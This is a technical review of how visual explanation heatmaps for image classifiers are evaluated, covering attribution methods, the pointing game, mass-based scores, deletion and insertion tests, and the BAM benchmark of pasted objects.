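# Testing visual explanations against known image regions, and the lack of a shared protocol

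## What a heatmap claims and what it can be checked against

An image classifier takes a picture and returns a score for each label on a fixed list, such as "train" or "boat". The scores alone don't show which part of the picture produced them. Visual explanation methods try to show this with a heatmap, also called a saliency map or attribution map, which gives each pixel or patch of the image a number for its importance to the model's output. An attribution method is a procedure that computes a heatmap for a given model, image and output class.

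Different attribution methods often give different heatmaps for the same picture, so researchers need a way to test them. One way is to compare the heatmap with a reference region, which is a part of the image that a person has outlined or that an experimenter has inserted to control its importance. The field has no agreed procedure for this. *A Survey on Interpretability in Visual Recognition* (Wan, Gao et al., 2025) lists the lack of unified evaluation metrics among the problems on which earlier surveys agree.

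If a classifier gives a photograph of a train on its tracks a high score for "train", and a heatmap has its highest values on the locomotive, most viewers will conclude that the classifier recognised the train by its locomotive, which is more than the heatmap's values support. *EXSUM* (Zhou, Ribeiro and Shah, 2022), a paper on language models, separates the mathematical description that a method computes from the interpretation that people attach to it. A gradient describes how the output responds to a tiny change in the input, and occlusion describes how much the output changes when part of the input is set to zero. Calling either of these "importance" is an interpretation.

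Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) point out in *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* that a classifier's single score for a class can be divided among an image's thousands of pixels in infinitely many ways. Each method uses its own rule to choose one.

### How the methods arrive at their numbers

The oldest gradient method treats the classifier as approximately linear near the given image. In *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) write the class score as S(I) ≈ wᵀI + b, where w is the derivative of the score with respect to the image. Each pixel's heatmap value is the largest absolute value of w across its three colour channels. The whole map takes one backward pass to compute. Simonyan et al. expected the high values to fall on the object and entered a localisation contest on that basis.

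Plain gradient maps look speckled. To reduce this, SmoothGrad (Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues, 2017) adds random noise to copies of the image, computes a gradient map for each copy and averages the maps. Using more than about 50 copies changes the averaged map very little.

Gradients have a second weakness: they vanish wherever the output has levelled off. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give a one-variable example, f(x) = 1 − max(1 − x, 0). As x goes from 0 to 2 the output climbs from 0 to 1, but at x = 2 the curve is flat, so the gradient gives x no credit at all. Their remedy, Integrated Gradients, starts from a baseline input x′ (for images, usually all black), moves in a straight line to the real input and accumulates the gradients on the way:

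IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

In the example, the slope is 1 for the first half of the path and 0 for the second, so x receives 2 × ½ = 1, the whole change in the output. In general, the pixel values add up to F(x) − F(x′).

Guided Backpropagation, introduced by Springenberg, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2014) in *Striving for Simplicity*, changes the backward pass. Most of these networks contain units that pass on positive values and turn negative ones into zero. At each such unit, the method drops the returning signal if that signal is negative or if the unit's input was negative during the forward pass. The resulting images are sharp, but Springenberg and colleagues note that the result is no longer a true gradient.

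*Grad-CAM* (2016) uses the small grids in the network's last convolutional layer, each of which responds to a different pattern. The method averages the gradient over each grid to get a weight, adds up the weighted grids and discards negative totals. The map is coarse because it has only one value per grid cell, and the grid may be only 7 by 7 for the whole picture.

*On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* (Bach, Binder and colleagues, 2015) introduced layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which distributes the class score backward through the network, layer by layer, to the pixels. *What is relevant in a text document?* states the rule that the shares in every layer must add up to the class score.

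Occlusion and LIME need no access to the network's internals. *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (2013) describes covering parts of the image and recording how the classifier's output changes. The parts that lower the score most when covered get the highest values. LIME, from *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016), fits a simple, readable model to the classifier's behaviour around one input. *A Survey of Explainable AI* (2023) describes LIME for text, which removes and restores words and records how the probabilities change. For images, the removable pieces are usually patches of similar neighbouring pixels.

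### Faithfulness and plausibility

A heatmap is faithful to the extent that it reflects what the model's output depends on, and plausible to the extent that it matches what a person would expect to matter. In *Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance*, Yang and Kim (2019) warn that a plausible heatmap is not necessarily faithful. For example, a map that traces an object's edges may look appealing even though the edges have nothing to do with the prediction.

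Early researchers judged heatmaps largely by how plausible they looked, because they had few other tests. Smilkov and colleagues inspected 200 random images and preferred maps that highlighted the object rather than the background. They acknowledged that, without a ground truth, one cannot know beforehand whether the speckle in a gradient map is noise or an accurate record of how the network works. If it is an accurate record, smoothing improves the map's appearance but makes it a worse explanation, because it removes information.

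In practice, a heatmap can have one of these two properties without the other. Shahbodaghkhan, Amirmazlaghani and colleagues (2026), in *SVD-Fusion CAM*, compared their own method with eight existing ones on brain scans with outlined tumours. Of the eight, LayerCAM, a relative of Grad-CAM, most often placed its highest value inside the tumour, on 30.7% of scans. The researchers then replaced the weights of the network's final classifying stage with random numbers, which destroys its ability to tell one tumour from another. LayerCAM's maps barely changed (their rank correlation with the originals was 0.92), so they can give a doctor very little information about the classifier.

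Reference regions can be annotated or constructed. An annotated reference is one that people drew to show where the object or finding is. Large photo collections already come with such boxes and outlines, so annotated references are easy to obtain, and several scoring schemes, including Shared Interest, compare heatmaps with them. A heatmap's agreement with an annotated reference directly measures plausibility, but it bears on faithfulness only if the model relies on what the annotator outlined. For a constructed reference, the experimenter controls how important the region is to the model through the data, the training or the model's design, as in Yang and Kim's benchmark of pasted objects.

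### A classifier that recognises trains by their tracks

Suppose that nearly every training photograph labelled "train" also shows rails, and that few other photographs do. Training scores the classifier only on whether it gives the whole image the right label, so a classifier that responds to rails will do about as well as one that responds to carriages.

Kolesnikov and Lampert (2016), in *Improving Weakly-Supervised Object Localization By Micro-Annotation*, used this case to explain why classifiers trained only on image labels are bad at locating certain objects. For each of 1,000 ImageNet classes, they took the regions that a network had marked as the object, grouped them by their internal features and asked a person which groups showed the object. In 182 classes, at least one group showed something else. Ignoring those groups raised the localisation score for speedboats from 42% to 80%.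 The problem persists for trains. *The effect of scene context on weakly supervised semantic segmentation* (2019) reports that one method of this kind labelled more than 45% of the background pixels in the train class as "train".

A simple score for a heatmap of the train photograph is the share of its total positive value that lies inside the train's outline.

| The classifier relies on | Heatmap highlights the train | Heatmap highlights the tracks |
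|---|---|---|
| the train | high score, faithful | low score, unfaithful |
| the tracks | high score, unfaithful | low score, faithful |

The score depends only on the column. Judging whether the heatmap is faithful also requires the row, which the outline of the train does not reveal. A low score can therefore mean either that the heatmap is wrong, or that it is right and the model used the background. High scores are just as ambiguous, which is easier to overlook. A method that always highlights the most conspicuous object would outscore a faithful method on the tracks classifier, and it would hide the flaw that a user most needs to see. Averaging over more photographs does not help, because the rails are in all of them.

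Kolesnikov and Lampert used class activation maps, the forerunner of Grad-CAM, and when a region landed on the wrong thing they attributed it to what the network had learnt, not to the map. That is a sensible guess for trains and rails, but it is harder to make for the brain scans of Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues. Two kinds of tumour in those scans, gliomas and meningiomas, take up similar amounts of the image. Yet their method put a median of 4.2 times as much of its total value on meningiomas as an even spread would, and only 1.7 times as much on gliomas. Gliomas have blurred margins and swelling around them, so the classifier may be using signs outside the tumour's outline, in which case the map is faithful but gets a low score. Or the map may simply be worse on gliomas. Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues favour the first explanation, but the scores are compatible with both.

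Deciding between the readings takes evidence about the model that does not come from the heatmap. One way to get it is to paint the train out of the picture, leave the tracks, and see whether the score for "train" stays high. Shetty, Schiele and Fritz (2018) did this at scale in *Not Using the Car to See the Sidewalk*, removing one object at a time from everyday photographs and using a second network to fill the hole. If a classifier relies on the object itself, removing that object should lower its score the most. In 34% of cases, removing some other object lowered the score more. That figure uses whichever other object lowered the score most in each image; averaging over the other objects gives 24%. It also leaves out scenery and lighting, because only labelled objects counted as context.

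Newer models also rely on context. In *Object-Only Is Not Context-Free*, Meivar and Avidan (2026) tested how well ten image encoders retrieved objects of the same category from a large database, first with the full query image and then with everything outside the object's outline painted grey. The encoders kept between 28% and 67% of their accuracy. On average, they kept 20% for the smallest third of objects and 80% for the largest third. The task was retrieval, not classification, and the grey paint itself caused some of the loss. Still, reliance on surroundings seems normal, especially for small objects, so heatmaps that faithfully show it will probably lose points when scored against object outlines.

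### Deleting and inserting pixels

Deletion and insertion tests are a rival approach that needs no reference region. The deletion test removes pixels in order from the highest heatmap value to the lowest and records the class score at each step. If the heatmap is faithful, the score should drop sharply early on, so a small area under the curve is good. The insertion test starts from an image with its content removed and restores pixels in the same order, so a large area is good. For the classifier that relies on tracks, both tests ought to favour the heatmap that highlights the tracks, as a test of faithfulness should. Comparing the heatmap with the outline of the train cannot do this.

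Removed pixels have to be replaced with something, and the resulting image resembles nothing in the training data. The score may therefore fall because important features are gone or because the replacement added noise. Sundararajan and colleagues raised this objection in 2017, and Wang and colleagues repeat it in their review. Retraining the classifier on altered images would address this, but, as Yang and Kim observe, it produces a different model from the one whose heatmap was being tested.

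The choice of filling matters too. Filling in a black locomotive with black changes almost nothing, while grey leaves a locomotive-shaped silhouette on the rails. Meivar and Avidan did not test heatmaps, but they measured how encoders react to such fillings. When a query failed under grey paint, the encoder's description of the object had moved towards those of objects on plain backgrounds, which means that the encoder had treated the paint as part of the image's content. When the filling was switched from grey to blur, the share of accuracy that encoders kept changed by an average of 5.4 percentage points, but the order of the ten encoders stayed nearly the same. Rankings may therefore change less than scores when the filling changes, but this needs to be tested separately for attribution methods.

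Deletion and insertion can also give conflicting results. On 180 brain scans, the main version of the method from Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues ranked first of ten on insertion and seventh of ten on deletion. They blame the deletion test, because their finely structured maps remove scattered pixels, which damages an image less than removing one solid region, and because altered scans lie far from the training data. This explanation may well be correct, but they have an interest in defending their own method, and the two curves can't show whether they are right.

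Sundararajan and colleagues could think of no empirical test that separated errors caused by altering the images from errors in the model or the attribution method. So they argued from axioms instead, such as the requirement that the values assigned to the pixels add up to the change in output. These axioms rule out some methods but still allow more than one. For the function min(x₁, x₂), with a baseline of zero and an input of (1, 3), Integrated Gradients gives all the credit to x₁, while a method from economics that meets the same axioms gives half to each. Sundararajan and colleagues concede that preferring one answer is somewhat subjective.

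Experimenters can also construct a reference. Yang and Kim accept that nobody knows exactly how important each feature is to a trained model, but an experimenter can make a feature matter more to one model than to another and then check whether the heatmaps reflect the difference. The feature's relative importance is then known in advance, and the test images resemble the training images. However, this knowledge covers only models and images made for the test. Applying the result to an ordinary classifier, whose reliance on tracks to recognize trains is unknown, requires assuming that the attribution method behaves the same way there.

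## The pointing game: is the highest value on the object?

Photo collections with outlined objects make it very easy to check whether a heatmap's highest value falls on the object. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2016) named this test the pointing game in *Top-down Neural Attention by Excitation Backprop*, and researchers still report it ten years later, often next to newer scores. The reference regions are annotated, so a hit directly shows only that the heatmap is plausible. In many everyday photographs, the object is so large that almost any point would fall on it, so a hit means little.

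### The procedure of 2016

Zhang and colleagues wanted to compare attribution methods on crowded photographs, where a heatmap for "dog" should differ from a heatmap for "sofa". They used two collections. PASCAL VOC 2007 (VOC07) has 4,952 test images with a box around each object. COCO has 80 object categories and exact outlines, and they used 40,137 of its images. They took three networks already trained on ImageNet and retrained only the last layer of each on the categories of the collection. The game then runs as follows:

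1. For every category that an image contains according to its annotations, compute one heatmap. An image with a dog and a sofa gets two.
2. Find the highest value in each heatmap.
3. Count a hit if that point lies on any annotated object of the category, or within 15 pixels of one. Otherwise count a miss.
4. Divide the hits by the hits plus misses within each category, then average over the categories, so that a rare category weighs as much as a common one.

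The 15-pixel margin allows for coarse heatmaps. The shorter side of every image measured 224 pixels, but class activation maps had only 7 values along that side. Each value covered a block 32 pixels wide, so a peak could miss a small object by half a block simply because the grid was too coarse to locate it more precisely.

Only the heatmap's highest point decides the outcome, so the heatmap doesn't have to cover the whole object. The classifier doesn't have to recognise the object either, because the annotations supply the category. Zhang and colleagues saw both as advantages because the game compares only where heatmaps point and needs little processing. They still blurred the maps from three of the rival methods, which slightly raised those methods' scores, and used separate images to choose the network layer for their own method.

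Computing one heatmap per category also checks whether a method distinguishes between categories. Gu, Yang and Tresp (2018), in *Understanding Individual Decisions of CNNs via Contrastive Backpropagation*, found that LRP produced nearly the same heatmap for "zebra" as for "African elephant" on photographs that showed both. Two identical heatmaps have the same peak, so they can score at most one hit out of two unless the animals' reference regions overlap.

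Zhang and colleagues' own method, Excitation Backprop, passes a signal from the class score back through the network. Each unit divides its signal among the inputs with positive weights, in proportion to weight times activity. A contrastive version also computes a signal for the opposite of the class ("not an elephant") and subtracts it, which removes what the two signals have in common. This version had the highest hit rate on both collections with all three networks.

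The contrastive version did worse than the plain version on a second test in the same paper. The researchers cut each heatmap off at a threshold, drew the tightest box around what remained and compared it with the annotated box. The contrastive version failed on 57.0% of ImageNet images and the plain version on 38.7%. Zhang and colleagues explain that the subtraction usually leaves only the most distinctive part of the object, which is enough to score a hit in the pointing game but too small to give a box around the whole object.

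### Pointing at the centre

Photographers tend to put their subject in the middle of the frame, so Zhang and colleagues included a baseline that always points at the centre of the image. It scored 69.5% on VOC07. On the oldest of the three networks, LRP scored 68.1%, slightly below this baseline.

They also reported results for a "difficult" subset. An image is difficult for a category if that category's objects together fill less than a quarter of the image and at least one other category is present. The hit rates below, in percent, are for GoogleNet, the network on which most methods did best.

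| Method | VOC07, all | VOC07, difficult | COCO, all | COCO, difficult |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image centre | 69.5 | 42.6 | 27.7 | 19.4 |
| LRP | 72.8 | 50.2 | 40.2 | 32.7 |
| Gradient | 79.3 | 61.4 | 42.6 | 36.3 |
| Class activation map | 80.8 | 61.9 | 41.6 | 35.0 |
| Excitation Backprop | 79.3 | 60.4 | 43.6 | 37.1 |
| Excitation Backprop, contrastive | 85.1 | 72.3 | 53.8 | 48.3 |

The gradient's hit rate on VOC07 is 79.3%. It misses 20.7% of the time and the centre point misses 30.5%, so the gradient's miss rate is only about a third lower. The contrastive method's is about half that of the centre point. The contrastive method leads class activation maps by 4.3 points on all VOC07 images and by 10.4 on the difficult ones. A hit rate is therefore hard to interpret without the centre baseline, and the difficult images separate the methods more clearly.

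The difficult subset has a drawback, however, because it consists of small objects with other things around them, and models seem to rely most on context in such images. Zhang and colleagues show a heatmap for "sink" that peaked on the faucet. They count it as a failure and explain that faucets often appear together with sinks. As with the train and its tracks, the heatmap may still have been faithful to the model.

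### The game in TorchRay

Fong, Patrick and Vedaldi (2019), in *Understanding Deep Networks via Extremal Perturbations and Smooth Masks*, rebuilt the pointing game with Zhang's help and released it in TorchRay, a public software library. They converted the original networks to the new software, and most of the scores stayed nearly the same. The centre baseline scored 69.6% on VOC07 and 42.4% on its difficult subset. On the network VGG16, the gradient's score changed from 76.0% to 76.3% and contrastive Excitation Backprop's from 80.0% to 79.9%.

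The exception was deconvolution, an older method related to Guided Backpropagation. Its score on VGG16 fell from 75.5% to 67.5%, from six points above the centre baseline to two points below it. Zhang and colleagues had used an improved variant of deconvolution, which may explain the gap. If so, the two papers report results for different procedures under the same name.

Fong and colleagues also had to adapt their own method to the game. The method searches for the region of a given size that keeps the class score highest when the rest of the picture is blurred. It produces a mask of ones and zeros, which has no single highest point, so they computed masks of four sizes, added them up and blurred the sum. For COCO they chose smaller sizes, because its objects are smaller. The score therefore reflects both the method and this conversion, which drew on knowledge of how large the objects in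 the test collection tend to be.

With this conversion, their method came first on VOC07 with VGG16, at 88.0%, ahead of Grad-CAM at 86.6% and contrastive Excitation Backprop at 79.9%. With the newer network ResNet-50, it came third at 88.9%, behind contrastive Excitation Backprop at 90.7% and Grad-CAM at 90.4%. The images, annotations and software were the same in both comparisons, so changing the network alone changed the ranking. Later researchers could use TorchRay to run the pointing game instead of writing their own code. Rebuffi, Fong and colleagues (2020), for example, did so in *There and Back Again* to evaluate another family of gradient methods.

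### Scoring more than the peak

Gu and colleagues ran the pointing game on the 50,000 validation images of ImageNet and found that pointing at the centre of the image did surprisingly well there too. To address this, they scored a larger part of the heatmap. They kept just enough of the highest values to make up p percent of the heatmap's energy, which is the sum of all its values. The result counts as a hit only if the whole remaining area lies inside the object's box.

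As p grows, more of the heatmap has to fit into the box, so fewer images score a hit. Gu and colleagues plotted the hit rate against p for two networks. Their method, a contrastive form of LRP, scored well above ordinary LRP at every threshold, but Guided Backpropagation beat it at some thresholds on VGG16. The rule penalizes speckled heatmaps heavily, since one speck outside the box turns a hit into a miss. And because each image has a single target object, a method can score well even if it highlights the same conspicuous object for every class, as Gu and colleagues had found LRP did with the zebras and elephants.

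The score from the train example, the share of positive value inside the outline, avoids the all-or-nothing decision. As a formula, this mass score is:

mass score = (sum of the values inside the region) / (sum of all values)

The mass score is the share of a heatmap's total value that falls on the object. Some papers call it the energy-based pointing game, others relevance mass accuracy or attribution localization. Suppose two heatmaps each have 4 by 4 cells, and the object covers four of them. Heatmap A has the value 5 on one of the object's cells and 1 on each of the other fifteen cells. The object's cells add up to 8 and the whole heatmap to 20, so the mass score is 8/20 = 0.40. Heatmap B has the value 4 on each of the object's cells, 5 on one background cell and 0 everywhere else, so its mass score is 16/21 = 0.76. In the pointing game, A is a hit and B is a miss, even though B has a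 much higher mass score.

The chance level is the score of a heatmap with the same value everywhere, which equals the region's share of the image, here 4/16 = 0.25. A large object therefore raises the mass score just as it raises the hit rate, but the baseline is known for every image.

Rescaling a heatmap can change its mass score. Dividing all values by the largest one leaves the score unchanged, but some researchers first subtract the smallest value so that every heatmap runs from 0 to 1. In heatmap A, this turns all the ones into zeros and raises the mass score from 0.40 to 1.00. The pointing game is unaffected because the peak stays in the same place.

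### Thirteen methods on eight models

Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues made the broadest recent comparison of the two scores in *Does Explainability Transfer?* (August 2026). They asked whether rankings of attribution methods on convolutional networks, the older type of image model, also hold for vision transformers, which cut the image into patches and exchange information between them through a mechanism called attention. They tested one convolutional network, ResNet-50, and seven transformers of different designs, one of them a hybrid with convolutional parts.

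Of the thirteen methods, six were based on gradients, two were Grad-CAM and its variant Grad-CAM++, three altered the input (occlusion, LIME and RISE, which hides random parts of the image), and two traced attention. The attention methods could run on only one of the models, ViT-B/16.

Nishankar and colleagues tested all models and methods on the same 1,000 images from ImageNet-S, which adds exact object outlines to ImageNet photographs. For the pointing game, they replaced each outline with the tightest rectangle around it. These boxes fill 59% of the picture on average, so a random point should land inside one about 59% of the time, and they measured 61%. The outlines fill only 18% of the picture, so less than a third of the boxed area shows the object.

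Good scores are common with such a large target. Eight of the eleven methods that could run on ResNet-50 scored at least 0.92 on it, and Grad-CAM scored a perfect 1.00 on three transformers. The researchers then computed the mass score inside the exact outline for six of the methods. The table gives both scores for Grad-CAM and for VarGrad, a variant of SmoothGrad that uses the variance of the noisy gradients instead of their average.

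| Model | Grad-CAM: peak in box | Grad-CAM: mass in outline | VarGrad: peak in box | VarGrad: mass in outline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 0.98 | 0.58 | 0.98 | 0.58 |
| ViT-B/16 | 0.93 | 0.56 | 0.76 | 0.40 |
| Swin-B | 1.00 | 0.51 | 0.71 | 0.39 |
| PVT-v2 | 0.84 | 0.43 | 0.88 | 0.53 |
| MaxViT-S | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.68 | 0.44 |
| MobileViT-v2 | 1.00 | 0.55 | 0.90 | 0.55 |
| EfficientViT-B1 | 0.70 | 0.39 | 0.90 | 0.54 |
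| EfficientViT-B2 | 0.55 | 0.27 | 0.92 | 0.57 |
| Chance level | 0.61 | 0.18 | 0.61 | 0.18 |

Grad-CAM's three perfect scores fall to between 0.51 and 0.60 because 40% to 49% of the total value in those heatmaps lies outside the object. No method exceeds 0.60 on any model.

Nishankar and colleagues conclude that Grad-CAM's apparent dominance is largely an artefact of the box, noting that VarGrad equals or beats it on five of the eight models when heatmaps are scored by mass. But VarGrad already equals or beats Grad-CAM on four of the eight in the pointing game, so the order of these two methods hardly changes. The main change is in how good the best heatmaps appear to be. The comparison also changes the reference region (from box to outline) and the score (from peak to mass) at the same time. Heatmaps with half their mass outside the outline may still peak on the object in every image, and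 a pointing game using the outlines would have shown whether Grad-CAM's do.

Coarseness explains part of the lost mass. On several of these models, the software stretches Grad-CAM's 7 by 7 grid smoothly over 224 by 224 pixels. A square object that fills 18% of such an image is about 95 pixels wide, or three grid cells. A smooth blob made of such large cells has to spill over the object's edges, whatever the model relied on. The researchers' preprocessing also affects the mass score. They dropped the signs of all values, so evidence against a class counts as much as evidence for it, and subtracted the smallest value from each heatmap.

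On the two EfficientViT models, however, Grad-CAM does poorly on both scores, and on the larger model its peak lands in the box less often than a random point. The fault probably lies with Grad-CAM rather than with a model that relies on the background, because occlusion, which measures how the model's output actually changes, put its peak in the box on 88% of images for the same model. Nishankar and colleagues suggest that the cause is the models' form of attention, which needs less computation and blends information from the whole image into every position. Grad-CAM can only locate something if the final grid varies from place to place, and on 20 images this grid varied about half as much as that of Swin-B.

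The researchers ranked the methods by hit rate on each model and correlated the rankings to measure how well they carry over from one model to another. Identical rankings would give a correlation of 1, and shuffled ones about 0. The correlation averaged 0.35 over all pairs of models, with a 95% interval from 0.21 to 0.48, and was 0.17 between ResNet-50 and EfficientViT-B2. Grad-CAM ranked first or tied for first on five models but last on EfficientViT-B2. SmoothGrad had the best average rank, although it seldom came first.

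Nishankar and colleagues acknowledge that these figures mix the effect of a model's design with that of its size, since the models range from about 9 to 88 million parameters. Eight models are also too few to separate methods with similar ranks. The statistical test could distinguish SmoothGrad only from the plain gradient and from the gradient multiplied by the input. The heatmaps also explain the class that each model predicted, whereas Zhang and colleagues used the true class. When a model mistakes a dog for a fox, the heatmap for "fox" is scored against the outline of the dog.

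The benchmark also includes two faithfulness tests that alter parts of the image and compare the change in the output with the heatmap's values. The methods were indistinguishable on one of them. On the other, higher values are better, and Grad-CAM scored highest on ResNet-50, where it also pointed well. On MaxViT-S, Grad-CAM had a perfect 1.00 in the pointing game but scored −0.093 on this test. The plain gradient scored highest there, at 0.307, although its peak fell in the box only 58% of the time. Differences between methods on this test narrowly missed statistical significance, and the test shares the problems of deletion tests because it uses altered images. Still, the MaxViT-S results are a reason not to treat a perfect hit rate as a sign of faithfulness.

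### Ties and blocky heatmaps

The pointing game assumes that a heatmap has one highest point, but many don't. LIME and KernelSHAP, a related method that estimates each patch's contribution with a formula from game theory, give every pixel in a patch the same value, so the maximum is a whole patch. Quantus, a widely used software library for such evaluations, counts a hit if any of the tied pixels lies in the reference region. If the highest-valued patch straddles the edge of the object, it therefore always counts as a hit.

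*Playing the Network Backward* (May 2026), which introduces a new attribution method, measures how much this rule matters. It uses 565 ImageNet-S images, with exact outlines as the reference. The median number of pixels that shared the maximum was 1,031 for KernelSHAP on ViT-B/16 and one for most of the gradient and LRP methods.

They then scored the same heatmaps in two other ways. In one, they drew one pixel at random from those that shared the maximum and calculated how often it would hit. In the other, they averaged each heatmap over 16 by 16 pixel blocks before finding the peak, so that all methods had the same resolution. The table gives results for ViT-B/16. LRP-γ is a version of LRP that gives extra weight to positive contributions, AttnLRP is a version for transformers, and TIBAV is another transformer method, whose heatmap is a 14 by 14 grid of uniform squares.

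| Method | Any tied pixel (Quantus) | One pixel drawn | Blocks of 16 × 16 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|
| KernelSHAP | 0.961 | 0.833 | 0.903 |
| LIME | 0.897 | 0.693 | 0.786 |
| TIBAV | 0.878 | 0.784 | 0.878 |
| LRP-γ | 0.873 | 0.873 | 0.968 |
| AttnLRP | 0.855 | 0.855 | 0.926 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.706 | 0.706 | 0.835 |

KernelSHAP leads clearly under the Quantus rule but falls behind both LRP variants when only a single pixel counts. LIME loses 20 points and drops below SmoothGrad. On ResNet-50, KernelSHAP also falls, from 0.965 to 0.825, behind Grad-CAM at 0.862. The stricter rule barely lowers Grad-CAM's hit rate, despite its coarse grid, because smooth enlargement leaves the heatmap with a single peak. TIBAV's squares were enlarged without smoothing and stay uniform, so how software enlarges a small heatmap can affect the hit rate.

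Averaging over blocks helps the methods with fine, speckled heatmaps. The clearest example is LRP-γ on the network VGG16, where the score rises from 0.692 to 0.908 because the highest pixel was often off the object while the strongest block was on it. At this common resolution, Grad-CAM, the related method LayerCAM and LRP-γ score almost the same on ResNet-50, at 0.958 or 0.959. Much of the difference between methods in the ordinary pointing game therefore comes from how fine-grained their heatmaps are.

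The researchers had a reason to look into ties, since KernelSHAP had beaten their own method under the Quantus rule. But their method doesn't come first under the stricter rules either, which makes the analysis more credible. The analysis may also apply to the results of Nishankar and colleagues, who computed their scores with Quantus. In their results for ViT-B/16, LIME came second with 0.87, probably in part because of ties.

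Ties don't affect the mass score, but sharpening the heatmap does. The method in *Playing the Network Backward* has a temperature setting that controls how strongly the heatmap concentrates on the main routes through the network. In one series of runs using the same ViT-B/16 model and images, changing only the temperature, from 1 to 0.3, raised the mass inside the outlines from 0.461 to 0.723.

The researchers had picked the main version of their method, with a temperature of 0.4, for its agreement with the outlines of 50 other images. It reached a mass score of 0.711, ahead of the best existing method at 0.644. It did worse than AttnLRP on a deletion test, scoring 7.48 against 6.43, where lower is better. The researchers acknowledge that sharpening can remove evidence that the network used but that lies outside the outline.

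## Yang and Kim's benchmark of pasted objects

When a heatmap for "sink" peaks on the faucet, it counts as a miss in the pointing game, although the model may have used the faucet. Yang and Kim reduce this uncertainty by making their own pictures and classifiers. In their benchmark, BAM (Benchmarking Attribution Methods), two classifiers learn different tasks from the same pictures, so that one needs an object that is useless to the other. Miró-Nicolau, Moyà-Alcover and Arias-Duart (2026), in *Exploring SAIG Methods for an Objective Evaluation of XAI*, reviewed sixteen image benchmarks with constructed references and found that only BAM uses relative importance.

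Relative importance also makes it possible to compare methods whose values are on different scales. An average value of 0.3 on a dog may be high for one attribution method and low for another. Simply requiring low values on whatever the model ignores would reward a method that gave every pixel a zero. Yang and Kim instead check whether each method gives the dog a higher value when explaining a classifier that needs dogs than when explaining one that doesn't.

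### Two classifiers trained on the same pictures

Yang and Kim cut objects out of COCO photographs along their annotated outlines and pasted them into photographs from MiniPlaces, a collection of scenes. They paired ten types of object with ten types of scene, which gave 100 combinations, such as a dog in a bamboo forest, and 100,000 images. They scaled each object to between a third and a half of the scene image and put it in a random place. The software's PyPI page, *BAM*, lists 90,000 of the images for training and 10,000 for testing.

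Every image has an object label, such as "dog", and a scene label, such as "bamboo forest". One classifier is trained to predict the object and another to predict the scene. Both are ResNet-50 networks pretrained on ImageNet. Each type of object appears equally often in every type of scene, so the presence of a dog does not help to predict the scene. Yang and Kim define a common feature as a recognisable group of pixels that recurs in one or more classes. A common feature that occurs in all the classes cannot help to tell them apart.

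That is a property of the data, and a network might still respond to the dog. Yang and Kim therefore tested both classifiers on pictures with one part missing. With ten classes, guessing gives an accuracy of 10%. The first version of their paper has these results:

| Test images | Object classifier | Scene classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Object pasted into scene | 91.1% | 94.0% |
| Scene without object | 9.7% | 93.6% |
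| Object on grey | 93.1% | 9.8% |

Without the objects, the object classifier does no better than guessing, while the scene classifier's accuracy barely changes. In the revised version of the paper, it rises from 94.0% to 95.5%. That version also reports how often a classifier becomes more confident when the part it should ignore is removed. The text gives 86.7% for the scene classifier, but the table lists that figure for the object classifier and 79.5% for the scene classifier. By either figure, a pasted object usually lowers the scene classifier's confidence, presumably because it hides part of the scene.

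For the scene classifier, this check avoids the main problem with deletion tests, which is that the network may react to the grey silhouette or blur left behind. Removing a pasted dog restores the original photograph. The object classifier did receive images with grey backgrounds, but its accuracy went up, so the grey can't have interfered much.

### A dog in one to ten scene classes

The two classifiers are opposite extremes. To get intermediate cases, Yang and Kim trained ten more scene classifiers. For the first, they pasted dogs into bamboo forests and nothing into the other nine scene classes, which makes a dog a very good sign of a bamboo forest. For the second, they pasted dogs into two classes, and so on up to all ten. A dog reveals less about the scene as more classes contain dogs.

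They then removed the dogs from the bamboo forests in the test set. The first classifier, trained with dogs in one class, fell from 97% to 78% accuracy on bamboo forests. With dogs in all ten classes, accuracy fell only from 95% to 93%. The drop did not shrink steadily as more classes contained dogs, since with dogs in two classes accuracy fell from 98% to 77%, slightly more than with dogs in one. Yang and Kim therefore compare the heatmaps with the measured drop in accuracy as well as with the number of classes containing dogs.

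Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021), in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, object that a scene classifier could always rely on the background alone, however closely the pasted object is tied to the label. This is true of the data, since a network can learn to recognise bamboo forests without using the dogs, even if dogs appear only there. The drop of 19 points is evidence that this particular network did use the dogs, but it is weaker evidence of how much, because the network also recognised 78% of the forests without a dog, and the results don't show how it weighed dog against background when both were present. Drops of 19 and 21 points also don't reliably rank neighbouring classifiers in the series. The objection does not affect the main comparison, however, because the background gives the object classifier no information about the object.

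### Three scores from one average

All of the benchmark's scores start from the average heatmap value inside the object's outline. For a classifier f and an image x, this region average is:

g(f, x) = (sum of the heatmap's values inside the region) / (number of pixels in the region)

The mass score divides the sum of the heatmap's values inside the object's region by the total of the whole heatmap. The region average divides the same sum by the region's area, so a large object has no built-in advantage, but the result depends on the scale of the heatmap's values.

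The model contrast score compares the two classifiers. Yang and Kim average g over correctly classified images, so that a classifier's mistakes do not count against the attribution method, and take the difference:

model contrast score = average g(object classifier, x) − average g(scene classifier, x)

Suppose that the dog covers four cells of a heatmap. A method gives these cells the values 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6 when it explains the object classifier, and 0.3, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.1 when it explains the scene classifier. The region averages are 0.75 and 0.20, so this image contributes a difference of 0.55. Yang and Kim use the same subtraction for the graded series, where the classifier trained on dogs in all ten classes is the one that should rely on the dog least.

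The input dependence rate keeps the scene classifier fixed and changes the picture. In one image the dog covers part of the bamboo, and in the other the bamboo is visible. Since the bamboo is evidence for the scene and the dog is not, the region should get a lower value when the dog is there:

input dependence rate = share of image pairs in which g(f, x with object) < g(f, x without object)

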